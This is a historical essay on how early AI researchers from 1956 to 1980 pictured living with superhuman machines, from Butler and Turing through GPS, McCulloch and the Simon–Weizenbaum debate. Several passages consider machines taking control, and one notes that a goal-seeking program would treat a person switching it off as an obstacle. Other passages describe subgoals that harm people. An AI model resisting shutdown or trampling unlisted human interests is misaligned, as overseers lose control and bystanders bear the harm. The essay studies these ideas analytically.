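# Servants, partners, successors and keepers in early AI researchers' pictures of superhuman machines, 1956–1980

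## Who was imagining machines smarter than people between 1956 and 1980, and what had they inherited?

Between 1956 and 1980, the founders of artificial intelligence wrote a great deal about how to make machines think but little about what would happen if they succeeded. Many of them expected machines to become better than people at most or all intellectual work. This report calls such machines *superhuman machines*, whatever the researchers called them. When they described life with these machines, often in a closing paragraph or an answer to a reporter, they usually described something pleasant or at least bearable. The machine would be a tireless assistant, a colleague, a worthy heir or, occasionally, an owner that kept people as pets and treated them well.

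### The field and its programs

The name "artificial intelligence" comes from a funding request that John McCarthy, a young mathematician at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire, made in August 1955 for a summer meeting on thinking machines. Three others signed it: Marvin Minsky of Harvard, who had built a machine that simulated learning in nerve nets; Nathaniel Rochester, a research manager at IBM; and Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories, who had developed the statistical theory of information. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) proposed a two-month study by ten men. They conjectured that one could in principle describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine could simulate it. They thought the computers of the day might be too slow and too small, but that the bigger obstacle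 was that nobody knew how to write programs that made full use of them. One of their seven topics was self-improvement. They wrote that a truly intelligent machine would probably improve itself and that schemes for this deserved study, but their three sentences on the topic did not discuss where the improvement might end.

Only McCarthy, Minsky and Ray Solomonoff stayed for the whole meeting in the summer of 1956, and most of the others came for much shorter visits. Arthur Samuel, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon also attended. Over the following years, research was concentrated in a few places. Newell and Simon worked at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh, Samuel at IBM, and Minsky at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). McCarthy went to MIT and then, in the early 1960s, to Stanford. In Britain, Donald Michie and Bernard Meltzer founded AI research at the University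 of Edinburgh.

The journalist Gilbert Burck surveyed the field for the business magazine *Fortune* in *Will the computer outwit man?* (1964). Most of the work he described used heuristic programs, which search for solutions by rules of thumb instead of trying every possibility. One example was Samuel's checkers program. A game of checkers offers something like 10⁴⁰ choices, far too many for any computer to go through, so the program looked some moves ahead and judged the positions it found there. Samuel added two learning routines. One stored past positions and how they had turned out, and the other adjusted how the program judged positions. By 1964 the program consistently beat him.

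Newell and Simon at Carnegie and J. C. Shaw at the RAND Corporation wrote the Logic Theory Program in 1956. It found proofs for theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead's treatise on the foundations of mathematics, and at least one of its proofs was shorter than theirs. The three men also wrote the General Problem Solver, which broke a large problem into smaller ones and reasoned about means and ends. Geoffrey Clarkson of MIT used it to imitate an investment trust officer and, in several real tests, predicted which shares the officer would buy and how many. Other programs answered English questions about baseball teams or family relationships.

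No chess program of 1964 played much better than an advanced novice, and nobody had got far in showing a machine how to form general concepts. Some of the more striking performances were also shallower than they looked. In *Computers and the Nature of Man*, Grabiner (1986) analyzes ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT described in 1966. ELIZA played a psychotherapist, picking out words such as "mother" and replying from a script. When nothing in the script fitted, it returned to an earlier remark that the patient had begun with "my". Weizenbaum was shocked that people believed it was thinking.

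Such programs were far from a superhuman machine, but Grabiner notes that some researchers with a program that solved a class of puzzles announced that they were on the track of simulating thought. There was an argument behind their confidence. John Kelly of Bell Laboratories and Oliver Selfridge of MIT, who disagreed about almost everything else, compared the field to pioneers at the edge of a new continent who had tried their axes on twigs. Some of the trees ahead might be miles thick, but the pioneers saw nothing, such as a river of lava, that would have shown their tools to be the wrong kind. If there was no obstacle in principle, the remaining question was how long the work would take, and some estimates were bold. Newell and Simon expected a program that could do practically everything a human brain can do. Burck reported that Minsky thought computers would in many ways be smarter than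 people in thirty years.

The British statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 of an "ultraintelligent machine", but not everyone in the field was interested in surpassing people. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, recalls that Seymour Papert, Minsky's colleague at MIT, spoke of a "superhuman-human fallacy". Papert found what ordinary people do every day interesting and difficult, and thought AI should not pursue superhuman feats.

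### Older pictures

The researchers who imagined machines smarter than people had predecessors. The most inventive was Samuel Butler, an Englishman who spent five years in New Zealand and, as Taylor and Dorin relate, read Darwin's *Origin of Species* there soon after its publication in 1859. On 13 June 1863 a Christchurch newspaper printed his letter *Darwin among the Machines*, signed Cellarius, which applied natural selection to engines and clocks. Butler argued that machines were developing far faster than animals or plants, and that their usefulness to people determined which kinds survived, as natural selection does for living things. People were also giving machines more and more power to regulate themselves, which he expected would be to machines what intellect had been to humanity. He concluded that "we are ourselves creating our own successors".

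Butler then made the prospect sound delightful. The machines would have no evil passions or regrets. A person would be to them what a horse or a dog is to a person, and would probably live better under their "beneficent rule" than in the wild. He expected them to be kind because they would need people to build, feed and repair them, which made the interests of the two races inseparable. But in the second-to-last paragraph he called for war to the death against every machine, and said that if anyone thought this impossible, that proved the servitude had already begun.

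Butler was joking at least part of the time, as when he regretted that courtship between steam engines still seemed so remote. But he returned to the subject in *Erewhon* (1872), a satirical novel about a country that has got rid of its machinery, and there he separated the cheerful and the alarming arguments. In *The Book of the Machines* (Butler, 1872), an Erewhonian writer says he fears none of the machines that exist, but he fears the speed at which they are changing and doubts that it will ever be safe to put much trust in a machine's moral sense. In a later chapter, *The Machines*, the writer's opponents take up the argument for kind masters, saying that people need not worry about their happiness so long as they remain in some way profitable to the machines. The writer rejects this, and his countrymen side with him. One critic answers that machines are only extra limbs that people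 keep outside their bodies. On that view a train is a kind of foot, and there is no reason to fear it will take over.

The public got its idea of robots from two twentieth-century writers. In the Czech writer Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, the source of the word "robot", a company manufactures artificial workers who rise up and exterminate humanity. Isaac Asimov's fictional robots, by contrast, obey because their makers have built obedience into them. *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (Hong, 2004) recounts that Asimov introduced three laws for his robots in 1942, the first of which forbids them to injure people.

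It is a fairly safe guess that most AI researchers had some of this in mind, since Burck could open an article for businessmen with Frankenstein's monster and the androids of science-fiction magazines and expect everyone to follow. We know that at least one did, because the British mathematician Alan Turing, whose work before the war had laid the foundations of computing, cited *Erewhon* by name.

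In *Can digital computers think?*, one of two talks from 1951, Turing (1951) told listeners to the BBC's Third Programme on 15 May that a thinking machine might think better than they did, "and then where should we be?" People might keep such machines subservient, for instance by switching off the power at strategic moments, but as a species they would still feel greatly humbled. He compared this to the possibility that the pig or the rat might overtake us. Nobody can rule that out, he said, but people don't worry about it because pigs and rats have been around for so long without getting much cleverer. He thought the machines were a closer danger and that, if they came at all, it would almost certainly be within the next thousand years.

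The other talk, *Intelligent machinery, a heretical theory* (Turing, 1951), does not mention the switch. Turing was addressing the '51 Society, a group in Manchester, and supposed for the sake of argument that intelligent machines were possible. Once machine thinking had started, he said, it would probably not take long "to outstrip our feeble powers". The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He concluded that we should expect them to take control at some stage, as Butler had described.

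Some later readers have taken these passages for comedy, others for mockery with a serious point. Turing did not explain what the machines would do with their control, or why they would want it. But he had raised the idea on national radio five years before the Dartmouth meeting, and Butler's version had been in print for most of a century. A researcher in 1960 who pictured only helpful machines was therefore leaving out a possibility that others had already described.

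### Four roles and three questions

Most of the pictures from 1956 to 1980 cast the superhuman machine in one of four roles. A *servant* works toward goals that people give it, however clever it becomes. Burck reported that Samuel expected businessmen to talk over their problems with computers in about twenty years, almost as they did with employees, and that he scoffed at the idea that the computer would have a will of its own. A *partner* shares the work with people, each doing what it does better. The American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider described this relationship in 1960 as *symbiosis*, a word he borrowed from biology. A *successor* takes humanity's place as the leading intelligence on earth, as Butler's machines do. A *keeper* has power over people and looks after them, on the model of Butler's comparison with the horse and the dog. The labels apply to passages, so a single author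 can fit several. Butler's letter includes a successor and a keeper, and its remark about inseparable interests suggests something of a partner too.

The last two kinds of machine are the *hostile machine*, which aims to harm or dominate people, like Čapek's robots, and the *indifferent machine*, which harms people without aiming to, because its goals give no weight to human interests. Norbert Wiener, a founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), warned in 1960 of an indifferent machine that would pursue a nominal victory in nuclear war at the cost of human survival. A goal here means the result a machine's behaviour aims at, not the steps it takes to get there.

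Whether a picture of superhuman machines is coherent depends mostly on who sets the machines' goals, who is stronger, and what keeps the arrangement in place. Butler's letter is hazy about goals. His machines want nothing and have no ambition, which makes it odd that they should end up ruling anybody. He was clear that they would be stronger, since they would hold supremacy over the world. They would treat people kindly only because they needed human mechanics. Butler saw that this protection would last only until machines could reproduce by themselves, and he allowed that people might bring that about, because it was in their interest to have machines that make machines.

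The makers of Asimov's robots decide what the robots may do, and build in a law that restrains them even when they are stronger than their owners. This control depends on whether the makers can write the law correctly. In Turing's broadcast, the safeguard is a power switch, which works as long as people can reach it and know when to use it.

### The evidence

The researchers themselves seldom set out a picture as fully as Butler did. Their views survive in the last pages of technical papers, in talks to managers and in magazine interviews. Many are asides of two or three sentences, so it is hard to tell why something was left out. Somebody who wrote that machines would be our helpers, and did not mention goals, may have had a view about goals or may never have thought about them. The occasion also matters, because a speaker facing managers worried about automation has reason to reassure them.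 Burck, who was also writing for business readers, told them that computers would not cause mass unemployment and ended by predicting that people would make the most of the machine.

Journalists' reports can also make it hard to tell exactly what researchers said or meant. The best-known version of Samuel's view, that man as the great originator "will necessarily be on top", appears in Burck's article without quotation marks, so the idea is presumably Samuel's but the wording may well be Burck's. Minsky's thirty-year forecast is also a paraphrase. Burck does quote Minsky directly on a coming era that "will quite possibly be dominated by intelligent problem-solving machines", but that clause alone doesn't show whether Minsky meant that machines would govern people or that they would be the era's defining technology, as steam engines once were.

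Statements also changed as writers repeated them. According to Burck, Simon predicted in 1957 that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion, discover an important new theorem and write music of aesthetic value, and that most psychological theories would take the form of computer programs or of statements about them. Grabiner, drawing on the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a fierce critic of the field, gives what looks like the same forecast, but dates it to 1960 and attributes it to unnamed "practitioners". This version omits the music and the psychology and adds the translation of natural languages.

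## Where did researchers of the time think a machine's goals would come from?

In the late 1950s, programs already followed the servant arrangement, in which people set the goals, so nobody had to argue for it. Someone typed in a problem, and the program worked on it until it found a solution or ran out of things to try. Some researchers expected much cleverer machines to get their goals in the same way. Others thought that a machine fit for human affairs would need a whole set of motives, which somebody would have to design. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch suggested that a machine might start with a couple of appetites and pick up the rest of its values by dealing with other machines.

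### Goals that someone types in

The General Problem Solver (GPS) shows the first arrangement most clearly. Newell, Shaw and Simon had a version of it in 1957. Newell and Simon (1958) described it in *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program*, dated 30 December, and the trade magazine *Computers and Automation* (1959) advertised an article about it on its cover the following July.

Newell and Simon explained the method with a domestic example in their 1972 book *Human Problem Solving*. A parent wants to take a son to nursery school. The boy is at home, so the difference between what the parent has and wants is one of distance. A car changes distance, but the car won't start, so getting it to work becomes a new goal. It needs a battery, and a repair shop has batteries, so the parent now wants the shop to fit one. The staff don't know this, which is a difference of communication, and a telephone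 removes it. The parent can phone straight away, so the plan starts with the call, then moves to the battery and finally the drive.

GPS handled this kind of reasoning, which its makers called means-ends analysis, with three types of goal. A "transform" goal was to turn one thing into another, such as a boy at home into a boy at school. If the two didn't match, the program set a "reduce" goal to remove the difference and looked in a table for an operator (an action it could take) that might do so. It then set an "apply" goal to use that operator. If the operator didn't fit the situation, as driving doesn't when the battery is flat, the program set another goal to make it fit and repeated the process one level down. When an attempt failed, the program could go back up a level and try something else.

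In *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2*, Newell (1963) described a program whose top goal came from the researchers. Its core dealt only with objects, operators and differences in the abstract, while separate packages held facts about particular subjects. The 1963 version had two complete packages, one for symbolic logic and one for the puzzle of getting missionaries and cannibals across a river. Another part, which Newell called the Experimenter, converted what the researchers typed and gave the core the problem they wanted it to attempt. The core could not replace this problem with one of its own. In one run, the problem was to transform "R, and if not P then Q" into "Q or P, and R".

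The program did choose its own lower-level goals. Nobody told it which intermediate expressions to aim for, just as the parent did not start out wanting a telephone. At any moment, Newell wrote, GPS was attempting one specific goal in a hierarchy, and it moved down to new subgoals or back up depending on how the attempt went. The hierarchy could hold about 150 goals at most, because each goal took up 100 to 150 words of computer memory and the working space was under 16,000 words.

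Minsky later asked what kind of process could give the impression of having a goal, in *Difference-Engines*, a section of his 1986 book *The Society of Mind*. He took GPS as his model. The machine needs a description of a desired situation and parts that respond to differences between that description and the actual situation, each acting to reduce its own difference. If Minsky was right, the machinery works the same way however it gets the description. The researchers typed it in because that was convenient, and a cleverer machine might acquire it some other way.

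According to Burck, Newell and Simon argued that a person is no more or less determinate than a computer, because genes supply the first program and everything after that depends on how the person absorbs and uses what life brings. Even so, when they forecast a program that could do practically everything a brain can do, they expected its activity to be "highly conditional on the task environment". Burck explained this as depending on the goal people set for the machine and on its ability to judge its own progress. This machine would be enormously more capable than GPS, but people would still give it its goals. On that point they did not disagree with Samuel, who denied that a machine could have a will.

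### Motives that someone has to design

The psychologist Ulric Neisser, who had worked with Selfridge on pattern recognition, thought that a machine with one purpose at a time lacked something important. In *The Imitation of Man by Machine*, published in *Science* in January 1963, he named three features of human thought that he could not find in any existing or proposed program. He wrote that human thinking draws on a person's growth and contributes to it, always involves feelings, and serves many motives at once, even when people believe they are concentrating on a single thing, while a program works only on its current problem. He did not think programmers could easily add this mixture of motives to a problem-solving program as one more rule of thumb. Burck described Neisser's views in *Fortune* the following year.

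Neisser concluded that machines were suitable for technical work but not for social, economic, military or moral decisions. The tests of success are fairly simple in technical work, but in government they are as subtle and mixed as human thinking. People also expect a human official to do the right thing when something unexpected happens, but a computer could deal only with situations its programmer had foreseen. Neisser said that if machines really thought as people do, there would be no more reason to fear them than to fear people.

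That last remark is less comforting than it sounds, because people have often had good reason to fear each other, and a machine with human motives and far more than human ability would not be comparable to a person. The rest of the argument is stronger, though the three features don't contribute equally to it. A machine that had never grown up or felt anything might still make acceptable decisions if it gave weight to everything people care about. Growth and emotion matter mainly because they are how people come to care about these things, and Neisser doubted that anyone would soon find a way to program those concerns into a machine.

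One researcher, whom Burck did not name, replied that people could program a computer to do a lot of things, "including acting just as foolishly as any human being", presumably meaning that nobody would want to. A machine's great merit was that it could think accurately about one thing without the mental luggage that people carry. This is a good answer for a machine that is designing a bridge, but a poor one for a machine that is deciding whose houses to knock down to make room for it. Burck himself recognised that where human motives are part of the problem, someone has to tell the machine exactly what they are, what to do about them and in which circumstances.

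Simon took up Neisser's challenge in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, a 1967 paper in *Psychological Review*. He accepted that human thought serves many motives and is closely tied to emotion, and he tried to show that a system that did one thing at a time, as GPS did, could behave the same way. It could queue its goals and work on each until the result was good enough or further effort seemed pointless. A single goal could also have several conditions, all of which a solution had to satisfy. Simon connected emotion with interruption. An animal that can think about only one thing at a time won't survive long unless something interrupts it when a predator appears, so it needs a second process that detects urgent events and bodily needs and can push the current goal aside.

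Simon's plan convincingly answers the claim that a one-track program must have a single motive, but it does much less to resolve Neisser's worry about decisions. Simon was offering a theory of how people think, and anyone who built a machine on his plan would still have to choose which needs went into the queue and which events were urgent enough to interrupt. The plan also weakens the typed-in goal's control over the machine. Nothing in GPS could displace the problem that the researchers had set, but a machine with Simon's interrupts might drop its owner's errand because its battery was low. Whether it returned to the errand would depend on how well somebody had designed the queue.

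### Goals that grow

McCulloch had been thinking about machines with motives for longer than either of them. He was best known for a 1943 paper with Walter Pitts that treated nerve cells as logical switches. In September 1952 he gave a talk in New York, *Toward Some Circuitry of Ethical Robots*, in which he asked what sort of machines could form a society and learn to discipline themselves in it. He published the talk in 1956.

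McCulloch started from feedback, the principle behind the governor on a steam engine, which cuts the steam when the engine runs too fast and lets more in when it runs too slowly. In some circuits the feedback loop runs out of the machine, through the world and back, and the machine corrects its behaviour against a target outside itself. He called these circuits appetitive. Without them, he thought, neither a person nor a machine would have any purpose beyond rearranging its own insides. When the loop passes through other people or other appetitive machines, the purposes become social, and he thought ethics could begin there.

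His example was chess. He imagined a day when half a dozen machines, or perhaps a hundred, could call each other up for a game. Their makers would build in only two feedbacks, a desire to play and a desire to win, and would not supply the rules. A beginner would move almost at random, and its opponent would quit whenever the beginner made an illegal move or too many losing ones. The beginner would work out the rules by remembering which moves had ended games and which had kept them going. It would then follow the rules, because otherwise nobody would play with it.

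McCulloch called this an *ethical* machine, since its makers had neither told it what it ought to do nor made it incapable of doing wrong. If they programmed the rules in, it was a *moral* machine, like someone who follows a revealed religion. If they wired it so that it could only make legal moves, it was merely *virtuous*, like the Noble Savage. All three might play equally well, but the ethical machine could also learn Go, checkers, or any other game the machines around it played. However, it could never be certain of the rules. It would probably conclude that nobody may move two pieces at once and then suffer "consternation" the first time an opponent castled. If an opponent cheated consistently, it would take the cheating for one of the rules.

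McCulloch had another reason to doubt that a machine's values must form a hierarchy with one goal at the top, as they always did in GPS a few years later. He pointed out that animals sometimes consistently prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. He reported that male rats deprived of both food and sex choose food over sex, sex over avoiding an electric shock, and avoiding the shock over food. A nervous system of six cells is enough to produce such circular preferences. An animal or machine that has them has no single thing it wants most.

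McCulloch's account is the most original of the period on where goals might come from, and he was candid about how little he had shown. He limited his model to two players because, with three, any two can gang up on the third, and he warned readers not to take it for an analysis of anything larger. By ethics he meant behaviour that develops within a group and serves that group's ends, so even a group of card cheats could meet his definition. The makers install the desire to play and the desire to win, and the machine develops only its knowledge of how to satisfy those desires among others.

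The good behaviour also depends on the opponent's freedom to walk away. That freedom is a real sanction between equals who can enjoy a game only together, but it would do little to restrain a machine that no longer needed its partner. Butler had seen the same weakness in his kindly machines. McCulloch said that a machine has to treat its fellows as creatures with appetites even if it only wants to use them, and he hoped this might be enough for "an ethic of enlightened selfishness". But understanding what others want also helps a swindler to cheat them.

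By 1975 researchers could talk about machines with objectives of their own without explaining where the objectives would come from. L. Stephen Coles, a senior research mathematician at the Stanford Research Institute, did so that March at a workshop on robots at the California Institute of Technology. In Caltech's *Speaking . . . Robotics*, Coles forecasts a fourth great blow to human vanity, after those from Copernicus, Darwin and Freud. He thought that in 50 to 100 years an intelligent computer would be able to communicate with people in a respectable subset of natural language. Part of its software would be directed at purposes, and such computers would have "autonomous internal objectives, depending on how they've been programmed".

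That phrase can be read in two ways. Coles may have meant only that the machine would keep its objectives in memory and act on them without waiting for instructions, in which case the programmer still chooses them and GPS was already a modest example. Or he may have meant that the program would let objectives develop which the programmer had not chosen. He didn't say which, because he was more interested in arguing that a computer which used the word "I" correctly, while acting on its own motives, would be self-aware. He admitted that this was a risky claim. He did not discuss whether people would like the computer's goals.

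### When the steps are the problem

All these writers were concerned with where the main goal comes from, but a program that chooses its own subgoals can cause trouble even when its main goal is harmless, as in the trip to nursery school. The course notes *General Problem Solver (GPS)* include a much simplified version of the program with two goals, to have money and to have the son at school. The program starts with money, so it counts the first goal as achieved. It then pays the repair shop and finishes with the boy at school and no money left, but never rechecks the first goal. With the goals in the opposite order, it reports that there is no solution. If the goals are to jump off a cliff and land safely, it finds a way to jump before working out how to land.

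These faults, described in a 1992 textbook by Peter Norvig, are in the simplified program, and GPS itself may not have had them. But researchers of the period did run into the first one. In the early 1970s Gerald Sussman at MIT wrote HACKER, a program that planned how to stack toy blocks, and found that a step toward one goal could undo a goal the program had already reached. He called this fault "prerequisite clobbers brother goal", and HACKER could repair it by rearranging its plan.

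Sussman considered this a bug. Both goals were on the list, so the program had what it needed to detect the clash. The problem is worse when nobody has listed the money, because the program then spends it and reports complete success, since nothing it was checking has gone wrong. The same applies to the mechanic, who appears in Newell and Simon's example only as something that has batteries.

David Johnson of the University of Washington and Arthur Kobler, a Seattle psychologist, came close to this point in an article in *Science* that Burck summarized in 1964. They imagined a computer planning a new highway's route from physical factors alone. The calculation might be correct and still put the road where it made the landscape ugly, because nobody had included appearance among the factors. They thought people were too ready to accept a neat, decisive answer to part of a question as an answer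 to the whole. Wiener's example of the war machine involves the same mistake with much higher stakes. Johnson and Kobler thought machines should not make decisions about human affairs without realistic human involvement until people had a better idea of what they wanted from the machines.

Burck thought the warnings valid but one-sided. He argued that computers force people to formulate their problems more thoroughly, so people could hardly miss the shortcomings of their programs. Stating a problem thoroughly helps with the goal, but a program like GPS chooses the subgoals after the person has stated the problem. Burck also argued that a company that left its judgment to a machine would soon lose out to smarter competitors. That works for mistakes that cost the company money, but people who live beside an ugly highway are not customers who can take their business elsewhere.

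Edward Fredkin, the director of Project MAC, MIT's large computing laboratory, did worry about the steps a machine might take toward a goal. In a talk at the same workshop as Coles, which Caltech printed alongside Coles's, Fredkin said he had long been unsure what a household robot should do about a burglar climbing in through the window. It could call the police, but the burglar might get away with something before they came. Shooting him would certainly stop the theft, but Fredkin thought it had "a lot of bad implications". He finally decided that the robot should crouch in a dark corner and bark ferociously. He accepted the goal of guarding the house and went through the possible means one at a time, ruling out those that people would not accept.

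Fredkin also hoped that every machine would look after itself and detect when it needed oil or a replacement part, so that people in poorer countries could run a tractor without having grown up around machinery. But a program that reasons as GPS did would treat its own breakdown as one more difference between the actual situation and the desired one, like the flat battery, and it would treat a person about to switch it off the same way. None of these writers drew that conclusion. GPS itself could do no harm of this kind because it could use only the operators its makers had supplied, which in 1963 were rules of logic and trips across a river in a boat, but a superhuman machine would be able to find others.

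## How did Herbert Simon answer people who feared for human dignity and work?

Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver could do little beyond logic exercises and puzzles, but Simon expected that later programs would soon do everything people do. He had been an economist and political scientist before he took up computers, and he wrote more than most of his colleagues about what such machines would mean for ordinary life. Burck's account of the fears of 1964 discussed unemployment first, then the fear that clever computers would leave most people in a "humiliating and intolerably inferior role". Simon used economics to answer the fear about work and the history of science to answer the fear about dignity.

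### Any work that a man can do

In November 1957 Simon gave a lecture on management that he had written with Newell, quoted at length in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020). The two men said that computers had so far helped managers only with problems that could be stated in numbers and solved by a known method. But an executive who drafts a sick-leave policy "is searching for words, not numbers", and often the goal itself is vague, as when somebody has to judge the quality of an educational system. Most of the important decisions in an organisation were of this looser kind, and Simon announced that computers were beginning to handle them too. He said that "there are now in the world machines that think, that learn, and that create", and that in a "visible future" they would deal with as wide a range of problems as the human mind does. In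 the same lecture he made his ten-year forecasts about chess, mathematics, music and psychology.

Simon warned his audience that there were still very few examples. Besides the Logic Theory Program, he could point to a program by Selfridge and G. P. Dinneen that learned to tell the letter O from the letter A, a computer that designed small electric motors, and another that composed music. In 1958 the mathematician Richard Bellman complained that it was irresponsible to say that machines think and create without carefully explaining those words. According to Gigerenzer and Goldstein, Simon and Newell replied that they meant the words exactly as people use them to describe human behaviour, so Simon could hardly comfort anyone by saying that the machines only seemed to think.

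Simon published two longer statements in 1960, a set of lectures called *The New Science of Management Decision* and an essay for a volume whose editors had asked him whether machines would manage the corporation. The economist Richard Langlois admires the essay and quotes it at length in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002). Simon wrote that machines could technically replace any and all human functions in organisations in "much less than twenty-five years". He would be surprised if nobody duplicated the brain's problem-solving abilities within the next decade, but "we are much further from replacing the eyes, the hands, and the legs".

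Simon collected the 1960 texts, with a new chapter on economics, in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965). The book contains his best-known forecast, quoted in RealClearHistory's *Computers Don't Give a Damn* (2020), that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do". Both this forecast and his twenty-five-year forecast of 1960 pointed to about 1985. A contributor to The New York Review of Books called the book the best short study of the subject and reported that Simon described himself as a technological radical but an economic conservative, meaning that he believed in the thinking machine but did not believe it would upset the economy.

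Simon's dates were wrong, but his guess about the order in which jobs would be automated was better. When he spoke to a business club in New York in 1983, he still saw no discernible limits to what people could program computers to do. *Computer intelligence* (Staples, 1983) reports that he told the club a college professor or a businessman had turned out to be much easier to automate than a bulldozer operator. The wrong dates don't undermine his reassurances, because he meant them for a world where the forecasts had come true. The fair test is to suppose that machines can do any work people can do, and ask whether people would have as little to worry about as he said.

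### Copernicus, Darwin and the thinking machine

Simon wrote at the end of his 1960 essay that people had lost their place at the centre of the universe, then their belief in their separate creation, then their confidence that reason governed what they did, and were now losing their monopoly on intelligence. He was confident that they would find a new way of describing their place in the universe that met their need for dignity. In *What Computers Mean for Man and Society*, a 1977 article in *Science*, he wrote that computers challenge an ethics founded on humanity's separateness from the rest of nature.

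Simon gave his plainest answer much later, in *Omni Interview* (Stewart, 1994). The journalist Doug Stewart asked him whether people wouldn't feel demeaned when a primitive computer did what had taken Russell and Whitehead ten years. Simon replied that he sometimes felt terribly demeaned that a horse could run so much faster than he could. He said people feel threatened whenever someone challenges the uniqueness of their species. They made trouble for Copernicus and Galileo over the position of the earth, and for Darwin over the descent of species, but he did not know that "anybody's been hurt by our not being in the center of the universe". He saw thinking as one more ability that people had regarded as peculiarly their own, and said that programs that think help to explain it in natural terms, as digestion and running are explained. He said people would get used to that too, and might go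 on to see themselves as part of a much larger system and stop worrying about whether they were unique.

The list of blows was a common one. Freud had drawn it up in 1917, with psychoanalysis as the latest, and Coles used it in his 1975 talk about self-aware computers. Coles drew a slightly different comfort from it. He said in Caltech that each revolution unsettled people until they "reknit the fabric of our claim to uniqueness" and could be proud of being human again. On this account, people kept their pride by finding something else that only they could do, which works as long as there is something left. A machine that thinks, and in Coles's forecast also says "I" and means it, leaves very little, and Coles did not say what the next claim would be. Simon's suggestion that people give up the competition holds up better, because it doesn't depend on people always having abilities that machines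 lack.

Simon's argument is reasonable as a prediction about feelings. People who learn that the earth goes round the sun do not generally lose their self-respect, and most chess players have gone on enjoying chess since a computer beat the world champion in 1997. It is more doubtful that Darwin's theory hurt nobody, since some people who invoked natural selection treated others as biologically inferior, although the theory did not require them to.

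A bigger difficulty is that Copernicus and Darwin changed only what people believed, whereas a superhuman machine would be a new participant in the world, better than people at most of what they do for a living. Simon's comparison with a horse comes closer, because a horse does outrun its owner. But people decide where the horse runs, so nobody finds its speed humiliating. The fear Burck reported was about people's role in the world as well as their opinion of themselves. Simon's history of science could reconcile people to having been wrong about themselves, but it would do much less to reassure someone who has no say in what happens next.

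### Weizenbaum's objection

Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA, told the same history but came to the opposite conclusion. In *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (Weizenbaum, 1972), he wrote that science has repeatedly diminished people, at least on a superficial view. Galileo moved them from the centre, Darwin put them among the animals, and Freud showed their rationality to be an illusion. Weizenbaum compared this with psychoanalysis, where patients usually resist painful suggestions, first by denying them and later by explaining them away. He asked what an analyst should make of a patient who seizes on a tentative and deeply humiliating suggestion and builds a new life on it. He then decided he had put the question too weakly, because in the case of computers the analyst had only coughed. Computer science had produced a few programs that worked in narrow settings, and people were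 already eager to believe it had shown them to be clockwork.

Weizenbaum therefore saw the calm that Simon hoped for as a sign that something was wrong. His example was Simon himself, who had written in *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969) that "a man, viewed as a behaving system, is quite simple". On this view, the complexity of a person's behaviour mostly reflects the complexity of the surroundings. Weizenbaum argued that if this is the whole truth about people, nobody can understand a person as an individual with deeply held values. "How does one insult a machine?" he asked. He meant that only someone with dignity can be insulted, so a person who accepts Simon's description has given up the dignity that Simon was promising to protect.

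Simon had reached his claim by considering an ant on a beach. The ant's path is very complicated because the beach is complicated, while the ant is only trying to get home around twigs and over little dunes. Simon proposed testing the same hypothesis with "man" in place of "ant", and said he believed it even of the whole man. Weizenbaum (1975) thought this substitution made a person's entire inner life irrelevant to his behaviour. Simon's evidence came from laboratory tasks such as solving arithmetic puzzles in code, learning concepts and holding items in short-term memory, and Weizenbaum accused him of looking only where his own assumptions cast light.

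This criticism is fair to Simon's words, but he meant something narrower. He explained to Stewart that the complicated environment includes what people have stored in memory. A person's upbringing, loyalties and regrets therefore count as environment, and only the machinery that searches through them is simple. So Simon did not have to deny that people have values of their own. But if everything that makes one person different from another belongs to the environment, the claim that people are simple is much weaker than it seemed, and Simon was careless to present it as a discovery about the whole man.

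Weizenbaum developed the moral side of his case in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). In Grabiner's summary, he held that the picture of people as information processors was both false and morally wrong. It belonged to a habit of treating people as means, looking for technical solutions to human problems and encouraging people to follow orders when they should be making moral choices. He had seen something like this after he described ELIZA, when some people proposed that similar programs could provide psychotherapy cheaply and on a large scale. He thought nobody would suggest this without already believing that a therapist is a complicated machine for answering remarks.

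The replies to Weizenbaum were angry. Grabiner reports that critics attacked his competence as a scientist, mistook him for a romantic opponent of technology and defended the benefits of technology in general, which he had not denied. McCarthy's review, *An Unreasonable Book* (1976), was more substantial. He found the book moralistic and incoherent. It also frightened him that Weizenbaum called some research obscene and wanted people not to do it, because officials could stretch such a vague standard to cover anything they disliked. To the objection about dignity, McCarthy replied that both mechanical and non-mechanical pictures of human beings had done great harm as political ideologies, because they let people reason their way into acts they would intuitively have considered immoral. He thought that how beliefs and wants fit into the physical world was a hard problem that computer models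 could help to solve.

McCarthy was right that a nobler theory of human nature doesn't protect people, since plenty of slaveholders believed in the immortal soul. The fact that thought is information processing also doesn't imply that pain is unimportant or that promises don't bind. But Weizenbaum worried mainly about what people would do with this description, and Grabiner agrees with him that thinking of people as programmed machines will affect decisions about how to treat them. Weizenbaum and Simon also meant different things by dignity. Simon was concerned with rank, and argued that people can live without being the cleverest or the most special. Someone who accepts this may still object to having a machine as a therapist, because that objection is about how people are treated, which was Weizenbaum's concern.

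### Bookkeepers, stenographers and cooks

Simon's argument about work distinguishes between what machines will be able to do and how people will use them. To predict that people will be able to build a machine for every job, he wrote in the 1960 essay, "says nothing of how we shall use them". That depends on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain from trade when each does what it gives up least to do, even if one of them is better at everything. Langlois illustrates it with a manager who is better than the secretary at both typing and managing. The manager may still do better to leave all the typing to the secretary, because every hour spent typing is an hour not spent managing.

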